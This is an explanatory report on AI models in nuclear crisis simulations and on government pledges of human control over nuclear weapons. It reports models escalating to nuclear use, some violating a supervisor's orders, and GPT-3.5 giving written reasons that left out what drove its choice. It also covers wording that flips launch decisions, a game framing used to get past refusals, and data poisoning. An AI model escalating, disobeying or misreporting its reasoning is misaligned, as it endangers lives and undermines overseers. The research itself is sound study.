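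A learned model finds patterns in examples and stores them as a vast set of numbers. Lin writes that people generally cannot turn those numbers back into rules they can understand. A leader who authorized such a model to launch would be delegating judgment, as Eisenhower did to his generals, but even if he asked it to agree on "the letter and the spirit" of his orders, he could not be sure what it had understood. Testing would show only how it behaved in the cases the testers had thought of.

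This weakens the threat as well as the safeguards. An adversary can avoid crossing a threshold set by a published rule, but nobody, including the government that owns it, can state exactly where a learned model's threshold lies. Even if that government published the model's weights, its rivals could not tell from inspecting them what would trigger a launch. They could run the model on simulated attacks, and might find one that it fails to detect.

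A government might combine a fixed rule with a learned model. Putin's system in the survey was to launch if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and Lowther and McGiffin's would have chosen among responses that a president had already approved. If a learned model did the detecting, the rule would stay fixed, but when it applied would depend on what the model classified as an attack. If the model mistook transport planes for bombers, it would trigger the response the president had ordered for a real attack.

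## How AI models and their human supervisors behave in simulated crises, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have tested how AI models behave in simulated crises, mostly using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let five such models make decisions for invented nations. All five escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 later models, including simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

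AI models are more likely to advise the people who hold launch authority than to hold it themselves. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that strategists already used chatbots for advice. The danger then depends on how good the advice is and whether the recipient can recognize a bad answer.

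### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play crisis games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

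The models picked from 30 actions, adapted from an escalation ladder that Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions. The table shows how often each model reached each of Payne's four nuclear thresholds in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself.

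| Model | Nuclear signaling (125) | Tactical use (450) | Threat of strategic attack (850) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 20 of the 21 games, which is the 95 percent figure reported in headlines. That figure may overstate how often a side fired a nuclear weapon, because threatening a strategic attack scores 850, which also counts as crossing the threshold. In one game, Claude chose that threat to stay "below actual nuclear use."

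Deadlines mattered most for GPT-5.2. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, while in the other 12 the players knew from the scenario when the crisis would end. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six. If deadlines made no difference, such a lopsided split in nuclear use would occur about three times in 1,000. But the deadline games also had different plots, such as the fear of a first strike or the fall of a regime, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

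In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. Open-ended games alone would have made GPT-5.2 seem cautious, but they leave out the deadline that a president always faces after a missile warning.

Three moves in the tournament ended in strategic nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose one of them. The other two came from a rule that Payne added to imitate technical failures, misunderstandings and unauthorized acts. When a side took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps, and only that side knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into strategic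 nuclear war.

A forum post titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. The title's count is right, but three events are too few to support a comparison, and Payne set the accident rate himself. The accident rule is more useful for illustrating Schelling's slope, where a player who stops just short of all-out war still accepts some chance of it.

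Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level moves, and after only 18 percent of moves at or above the tactical threshold. In one game, two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they went nuclear on the fourth turn and finished the game in seven. One game proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that more credible threats make a crisis safer.

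### Why no model made a concession

The ladder included eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model used any of them in about 650 moves. The models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which happened 45 times.

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no compromise could leave both better off. Khrushchev made a concession when he agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, but he also avoided a war that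 would have killed millions of his own people. Under Payne's scoring, a player got little credit for avoiding such a war.

The prompts pushed the same way. In one scenario the challenger read that "this opportunity may not come again," and one leader's profile gave him a high tolerance for risk. Still, the rules and prompts don't fully explain the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 let itself lose its open-ended games slowly, yet it never tried even a token concession.

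In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear states with AI players and concluded that nobody knows what causes AI models to escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 study with Rivera and directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, had earlier told Politico much the same. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, as quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

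### Asking the same question five times

Payne's games were long and expensive to repeat, so they could not show whether a model would make the same choice twice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short multiple-choice questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 asked how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. The researchers varied the country and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

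In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

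The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42 percent of prompts. An officer who disliked such a model's advice and asked again might well get the answer he wanted.

Some of this inconsistency arises because the study shuffled the order of the options every time and used a setting that lets chance affect each answer. A setting with less randomness would make the answers more repeatable but no more likely to be right. Google's Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

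The country named in the scenario affected the models' choices more than added pressure did. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when deciding for North Korea, compared with 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising the idea of a strategic nuclear strike added at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

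Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, does not present it as a step toward automated decisions. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on December 3, the company's researchers wrote that they did not think AI should make nuclear decisions.

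### Changing the language

A prompt can also change a model's answer without changing any fact in the scenario. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a non-nuclear one. The prompt stated that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. A launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. The model's side was losing in one version, level in another and already winning in the third.

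In games where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time in English but 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched 40 percent of the time in English and never in Japanese. When only a launch could prevent defeat, it launched at least 90 percent of the time in both languages. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

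Using a language other than English did not always reduce launches. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched from a winning position in 53 percent of English runs and 13 percent of Japanese runs, but in every French and Portuguese run. A safety test in one language may therefore overstate the risk in some languages and understate it in others.

To find the cause, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in, separately from the language of the prompt. The table gives Sonnet's launch rates from a winning position, with 30 runs in each cell.

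| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning causes the effect. Japanese reasoning often included moral concerns and deaths that the prompt had not mentioned, perhaps because Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims. But the instruction itself also had a large effect. With the same English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched 40 percent of the time. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the rate by 53 percentage points, while telling it to reason in Japanese hardly changed it. An official could have more than doubled the number of launches by adding a harmless-looking request for careful analysis.

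This setup encouraged a launch more openly than Payne's did, because launching was always the best move. It can show that wording changes a model's choice, but not how often the model would recommend a strike in a realistic crisis, where the other side might retaliate.

### People who receive a machine's warning

A person who must approve a machine's recommendation is a safeguard only if he is willing to reject it, as Petrov was in 1983. Automation bias makes people less willing to do so. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that Army investigators found automation bias to be a factor in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

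An experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. Each went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, and had less than two minutes in each to decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Everyone saw 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden silence in North Korean communications, and some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

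Of the people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those whose AI had made one obvious mistake earlier. Letting operators see a system fail during training may therefore be an easy way to reduce automation bias, though the effect could fade if the system then works well for years.

The groups were small, with about 35 to 45 people each judging by the percentages, so eight people account for the gap between the first two. Most participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human analyst, so participants may have deferred to the advice because it seemed expert, not because it came from a machine.

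The experiment also ran two older language models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, through the same five crises ten times under each condition. Neither model launched in the fifth crisis when it had no AI advice. When the advice had been reliable in the earlier crises, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine, GPT-3.5's written reasons left out the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. A second model may therefore be a poor check on the first if it can see the first one's answer, and its written reasons may not show what led to its conclusion.

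### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared machine advice with human advice. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide within seconds whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw an opinion that was attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

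In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer for themselves. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9 percent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets switched about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary trust in a colleague.

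The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested, even though this label had no connection in the experiment with whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and with real equipment it might be. A contractor's assurance could affect an officer in the same way.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust, but the figure is probably too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant changed an answer. Judging by the number of rounds they analyzed, they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start, and so counted agreement as rejection.

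More education about AI does not steadily reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 people and found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little showed automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. A short course could therefore make an operator more trusting of AI.

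### Teams that chose to automate retaliation

People may also decide, before a crisis peaks, to let nuclear weapons launch without human approval. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the war games on cyber weapons that Schwartz and Horowitz cited, which involved 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor had taken over one of the state's regions. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably disable their nuclear command system with a cyberattack. Others learned that they could do this to the enemy, and the rest learned both or neither.

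No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of those teams had a cyber weapon. Having a nuclear expert did not obviously make teams less likely to plan nuclear use. Six of the 48 teams with an expert included nuclear weapons in their plans, compared with three of the 49 without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

A vulnerable command system did not lead teams to strike first. Several players said they doubted their weapons would still work. But many teams with vulnerable systems chose to delegate or automate launch authority. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces." Another would have let junior commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. A third would have announced that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear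 attack or lost the war.

In about three hours of play, people reinvented pre-delegation and a system close to Perimeter. Unlike the Soviet leadership, some of them also planned to tell the enemy about it. They took less care over the conditions for firing, since a cyberattack is hard to trace or to distinguish from a breakdown. The game could not test how these plans would have worked, because each team submitted one plan per scenario and never faced an opponent's reply.

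### Are the models more warlike than people?

It is tempting to set the 95 percent of Payne's games that crossed the tactical threshold against the 9 percent of Schneider's teams that used nuclear weapons. But each team made a single decision in the second scenario. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. Suppose that every decision carried a 9 percent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others. The chance of at least one use in a game would then be:

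1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The two percentages are therefore not evidence that people and models behave differently. But this does not show that people would have played like the models, because real decisions are not independent and Schneider's second scenario began on the brink of nuclear war. When Jensen and colleagues asked models for a single decision, the models chose nuclear use less often than Schneider's teams did, though the scenarios differed.

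The thesis experiment allowed a fair comparison because people and models faced the same five crises under the same rules. GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than the human participants. GPT-4 also launched more often, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both models are now long out of date. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2024 game by Lamparth and others in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a conflict between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options.

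Simulations may misrepresent how both people and models would behave in a real crisis. Volunteers know that nobody will die, which may make them more willing to launch. Touchent described the crisis to the models as an academic game because several of them, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The game format removed these refusals from the results, though in a real command post a refusal might prevent a disaster or leave an officer without the analysis he was relying on.

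The larger experiments also lag behind the newest models. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent tested Sonnet 4.6. By November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) was informally testing the Claude 5.5 family alongside versions of GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. In one scenario, an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's side, and destroying it would kill 1,000 on the enemy's.

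Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from an invented country and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Opus 5.5, two models from the same family, so a government could not assume that a test of one model applied to the others. Jensen and colleagues add that a deployed model, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the version they tested.

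## Current promises of human control, and conditions for giving a machine authority

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. None of these promises is a treaty, and they differ over which steps a person must control between the first warning and the launch.

### Nuclear promises

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in July 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to maintaining "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise beyond the launch itself to warning and advice. But the three governments did not define "critical," and Su, Wan and colleagues (2025),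 in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that no state had fully explained which actions must remain under human control. The promise presumably does not cover every step that informs a president, because computers have been deciding whether a satellite has detected a rocket since at least the Soviet alarm of 1983.

The understanding that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima on November 16, 2024 is narrower. According to the American summary, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the two presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," which does not cover anything that happens before that decision.

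Both promises require a human being, but they don't specify which one or when he has to decide. Eisenhower's generals would have satisfied them, and by most accounts the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have too. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president would approve responses in advance and a machine would match them to an attack. He could claim to have kept control of the decision, as the Lima wording requires. The 2022 wording would be harder to satisfy, because the machine would be executing the decision alone.

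In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the U.S. Congress also wrote into law a national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." Congress listed three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from the command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The third applies only after the president has decided. The section contains no ban or penalty. Congress also welcomed AI as a way to secure communications and early-warning networks, plan more efficiently and model how weapons work, though it called for particular care.

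A Senate bill, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would go further and forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2023, members of both houses had introduced bills to block funding for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system.

In 2024, Pakistan, France, Britain and the United States endorsed an international plan on military AI that included human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

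### The vote of December 2025

In the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." The resolution passed on December 1, 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

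No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. The United States, China, Britain and France declined to support the resolution even though it took note of their own promises.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) suggests that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that might later restrict their strategy. The scope of the demand could also explain the votes, since a government can keep a person in charge of the launch decision and still want software to route messages or sort sensor data without oversight of every step.

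The Trump administration objected to international rules on military AI more generally. On the same day, the United States voted against a broader resolution, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology."

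Some governments without nuclear weapons have a different objection. According to Su and colleagues, their officials fear that insisting on human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of this, the United States left the principle out of a declaration on military AI that it was seeking support for in 2023.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about the result. According to Bessent, both presidents wanted people to "always be involved" in military decisions made by SI ("super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI), which should not be "autonomous for major military actions."

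This is the only American understanding with China that covers non-nuclear force, but its wording is loose. "Involved" is weaker than "in control," since an officer who only watches a screen could count as involved. The ban on autonomy applies only to "major" actions, and Bessent did not define "major," so the ban might not cover shooting down an airliner, as the *Vincennes* did.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Two months earlier, after Xi's visit to the White House, the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan points out that these have no means of enforcement or verification. She considers them confidence-building measures, which can reduce suspicion between rivals without limiting what either side builds.

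### Russia and the problem of checking

Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. General Karakayev, the missile commander who confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, came closest to stating one for Russia in a December 2024 interview cited by Su and colleagues. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because AI had not been "fully studied and worked out" even for routine tasks, and that weapons of such power need "constant human attention." The word "currently" leaves room for a change of policy once the technology improves.

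A Russian promise would be as hard to check as the others. The same missile, console and radio link can be used whether or not a system needs a person's approval to launch, and a government can switch between the two arrangements by changing the software. The Observer Research Foundation reports that states without nuclear weapons see this difficulty as a danger in itself, because each nuclear power may assume the worst about its rivals. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

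The promises still have some value. An official who wanted to automate a launch would have to explain why the government was abandoning a public position, and members of Congress could cite section 1638 as a standard against the plan. But the promises give a rival very little evidence about what a computer will do in a crisis.

### Warning, advice and non-nuclear force

Under the Lima understanding, an AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person approved the launch. Su and colleagues warn that automation bias could lead people to mistake such recommendations for their own judgment. A government could then fully keep its promise even if the person approving the launch added almost nothing to the decision.

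The Pentagon's rules for conventional weapons are weaker than its nuclear policy of keeping a human in the loop. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American officials avoid the phrase "human in the loop" for conventional weapons because it suggests that someone controls the weapon continuously until impact, which is often technically impossible.

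Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rules either. The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that on November 21, 2026, after a week of negotiation, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the forum works by consensus, so any government can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

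Non-nuclear attacks can bring a country much closer to deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his government had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. In 2024 and 2025, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches alone does not cover attacks like these, even though they may leave a nuclear power with less warning or less time to decide.

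### Three grants of authority compared

Eisenhower delegated authority for air defense first because it left so little time to decide, and governments may well start there when they give authority to machines. The table compares a hypothetical AI system with Eisenhower's instructions of 1959 and 1960 and with Perimeter as most accounts describe it. The AI system protects a naval base and has authority to fire conventional missiles at any aircraft it classifies as attacking.

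| | Eisenhower's instructions | Perimeter | AI air-defense system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A major attack, with no time or means to ask the president; a senior officer judges | Leaders switch the system on, sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow fails; duty officers then decide | Software classifies an aircraft as attacking |
| Independent confirmation | Authentication of an attack on the United States, although lost communications could count as evidence | Several kinds of blast sensor and a check on communications, but one bomb on Moscow could satisfy both | None, unless the designers require a second kind of sensor to agree |
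| Limits on force | No strikes on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack | None known | The number and range of the missiles loaded |
| Expiry | When the commander could reach the president or a successor | No known time limit once switched on | None, unless the designers add one |
| Recall | Possible for bombers, impossible for missiles | Impossible once the nuclear missiles launch | Possible for a few seconds, if the missile can receive an order to destroy itself |
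| Adversary's knowledge | Little beyond the air-defense authority, which a general disclosed in 1957 | No detailed public account before 1993 | Can learn that it exists and test how it reacts |

Eisenhower's rule on expiry would need a different form for a machine. His generals were supposed to notice when communications returned and ask for instructions. A machine's authority could instead lapse every hour unless an officer renewed it, so that a broken link would end it. In Perimeter, by contrast, a broken link was one of the conditions for launching.

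An hourly renewal would make no sense for a system meant to retaliate after its leaders were dead. It would make the naval base more vulnerable, since an enemy could jam the link and then attack. The designers might let the system keep firing at incoming missiles, which carry no crew, but not at aircraft, if the renewal didn't arrive. The system would still have to tell missiles from aircraft, and the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had classified the plane as a missile.

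Confirmation from a second sensor is easier to add. An infrared camera and a radar work on different principles, so one can contradict the other. A missing transponder signal or an unanswered warning would be poor confirmation, because transponders fail and an airliner's crew may not hear the warning.

### Where the comparison fails

No American commander ever used the nuclear authority Eisenhower delegated, and Perimeter never ordered a real attack. An air-defense system would use its authority constantly, because it would have to decide whether to shoot at every passing airliner. An error rate that would be negligible for a general who might act once in his career becomes serious in a machine that classifies a thousand aircraft a day.

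Copies of one program also share its faults. Suppose a system wrongly decides to fire once in every 10,000 judgments, and a second system with the same error rate must agree before it can shoot. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 100 million judgments. At 1,000 judgments a day, that is one mistaken shot every 274 years on average. If the second system is a copy of the first and uses the same data, it adds no protection, and a mistaken shot occurs every ten days on average. Two different programs might share, say, a tenth of their errors because their makers trained them on similar examples. They would then fire by mistake about every 100 days, but an engineer who assumed their errors were independent would predict 274 years.

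An average error rate also holds only if nobody is trying to cause the errors. An enemy who finds the one radar pattern in 10,000 that makes the system fire can produce that pattern whenever he likes. Su and colleagues add that he might corrupt the system's training data. A third country could use either method to make two others shoot at each other. People can be deceived too, but a trick that works on one officer may fail on the next, and officers can compare what they saw.

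A machine may also have no reason to doubt its orders. Petrov doubted the satellite alarm because of what he knew from outside the data. A program can use such knowledge only if its designers supplied it or its training happened to include it. Designers could tell the base's system that attacks are rare in peacetime, but they would find it harder to prepare the system for someone loading an exercise into the live radar feed.

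### The case for the machine

People have weaknesses too, such as the exhaustion of B-59's captain and the false reports aboard the *Vincennes* that an aircraft was descending. A machine does not get tired or frightened, or care what its superiors think. The Observer Research Foundation argues that AI could process information more accurately, reduce false alarms and so help prevent accidental launches. Su and colleagues note that faster detection could give leaders more time to respond.

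Engineers can also test a machine on a scale that is impossible with people. If a system gets through 30,000 simulated encounters without a mistaken shot, they can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate in such encounters is below 1 in 10,000, because a worse system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At one encounter a second, the test takes just over eight hours. A crew that practiced 20 encounters a day would need about four years to finish it, and some members would leave before then. Engineers can also correct a fault in every copy at once, whereas Eisenhower could only hope that each general understood his orders the same way.

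This argument is strong when the system's job resembles its tests. Air defenders can fly real aircraft and fire at real targets on a range, and they collect records of civilian traffic every day. The argument is much weaker for nuclear warning, where a million simulated attacks would mostly measure how well the system's output matched the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulation.

Testing also has to include the people and equipment around the machine. In 2003, the officers of the second Patriot battery had apparently overlooked its automatic mode, a problem that a test of the software alone would not have revealed.

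### How one mistaken shot could spread

The following example uses invented numbers. Two rival bases each have an automatic air-defense system. One system makes 1,000 judgments a day and wrongly decides to fire in 1 of every 10,000. It fires by mistake about once every ten days, and the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a month is 95 percent.

Now suppose that every shot, from either side, draws an automatic reply with probability r. The mistaken shot counts as one. The chance of a second shot is r, the chance of a third is r², and so on. The expected length of the exchange is:

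1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If the chance of a reply, r, is 0.5, the expected exchange is 2 shots, and at 0.9 it is 10. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the average to 5. Some exchanges would run much longer than average. At r = 0.9, about one in seven would reach 20 shots.

The formula assumes that each side answers with a single missile. If a system replies with two, and each of those can draw its own reply, the expected number of missiles fired has no limit once r passes 0.5. The exchange might then end only when the launchers are empty or someone switches a system off.

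A system can pause for human approval before the first shot or before a reply. If people reject nine out of ten mistaken recommendations to fire, mistaken shots fall from one every ten days to one every 100 days. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people might reject far fewer, especially after the machine has been right for months.

A pause for review lowers the chance of a reply even if nobody catches the first mistake. If reviewers approve only half of the replies that the machines would have fired, for example, the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.45 on any side that pauses.

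| Who pauses before replying | Expected shots per mistaken shot | Expected shots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 365 |
| Only the side that fired by mistake | 3.2 | 117 |
| Only the side it fired on | 2.4 | 89 |
| Both sides | 1.8 | 66 |

A government that adopts a pause alone gets most of the benefit, because an exchange needs both sides to keep firing. It does not have to trust its rival's promises or inspect its rival's software. This is a better reason for a pause than any of the declarations, which a rival cannot verify.

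The pause also makes a real attack more dangerous. Suppose it prevents 0.09 mistaken shots a day by stopping nine in ten, but raises the chance of losing a ship in each real attack by five percentage points. If a lost ship and a mistaken shot do equal harm, the pause is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than about two real attacks a day. In peacetime, the pause is clearly the better choice, and the case for it is stronger still if a mistaken shot could start a war. A fleet under daily missile attack could reasonably choose automatic fire, but it would need a way to return to human approval when the attacks stopped.

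The machine's target also matters. Intercepting a missile over one's own base seldom gives the other side a reason to reply. Firing at the aircraft that launched the missile is more likely to provoke a reply, and firing at the aircraft's home airfield is even more likely to. A government could allow automatic interception but require a person's approval to fire at the aircraft or the airfield, much as Feaver and Geers would separate blocking a cyberattack from striking back.

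Rivals could also reduce mistaken shots by keeping their aircraft farther apart. Halving the number of close encounters might cut mistaken shots by about half, with no change to either system. Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept outright bans on useful military technology and suggest rules for behavior instead, citing the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. Each side can observe whether the other keeps its distance, even though it can't observe the other's code.

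### A numerical limit on accidental launches

Su and colleagues cite experts who call promises of human control "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks. One possible benchmark is a limit on the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear launch. A government would have to show that its whole system, including people, sensors and software, stayed below that limit.

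Such a limit would not depend on the meaning of "human control." It would apply equally to a badly trained officer and a badly trained model, and a government that added AI to its warning system would have to estimate whether this had raised or lowered the risk. American weapon design standards have set a similar limit since 1968, allowing at most a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions over a warhead's lifetime.

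Engineers can burn, drop and crush the parts of a warhead to support a figure like that, but nobody can repeat a crisis thousands of times. The historical record is too short to help much. The nuclear-armed states have together kept nuclear weapons for roughly 500 country-years without a known accidental launch. At 95 percent confidence, that shows only that the risk is below about 3/500, or 0.6 percent per country per year, which is ten times the limit in the earlier example of a deterrent device that fires by mistake. Showing in the same way that the risk is below one in a million a year would take three million country-years without an accident.

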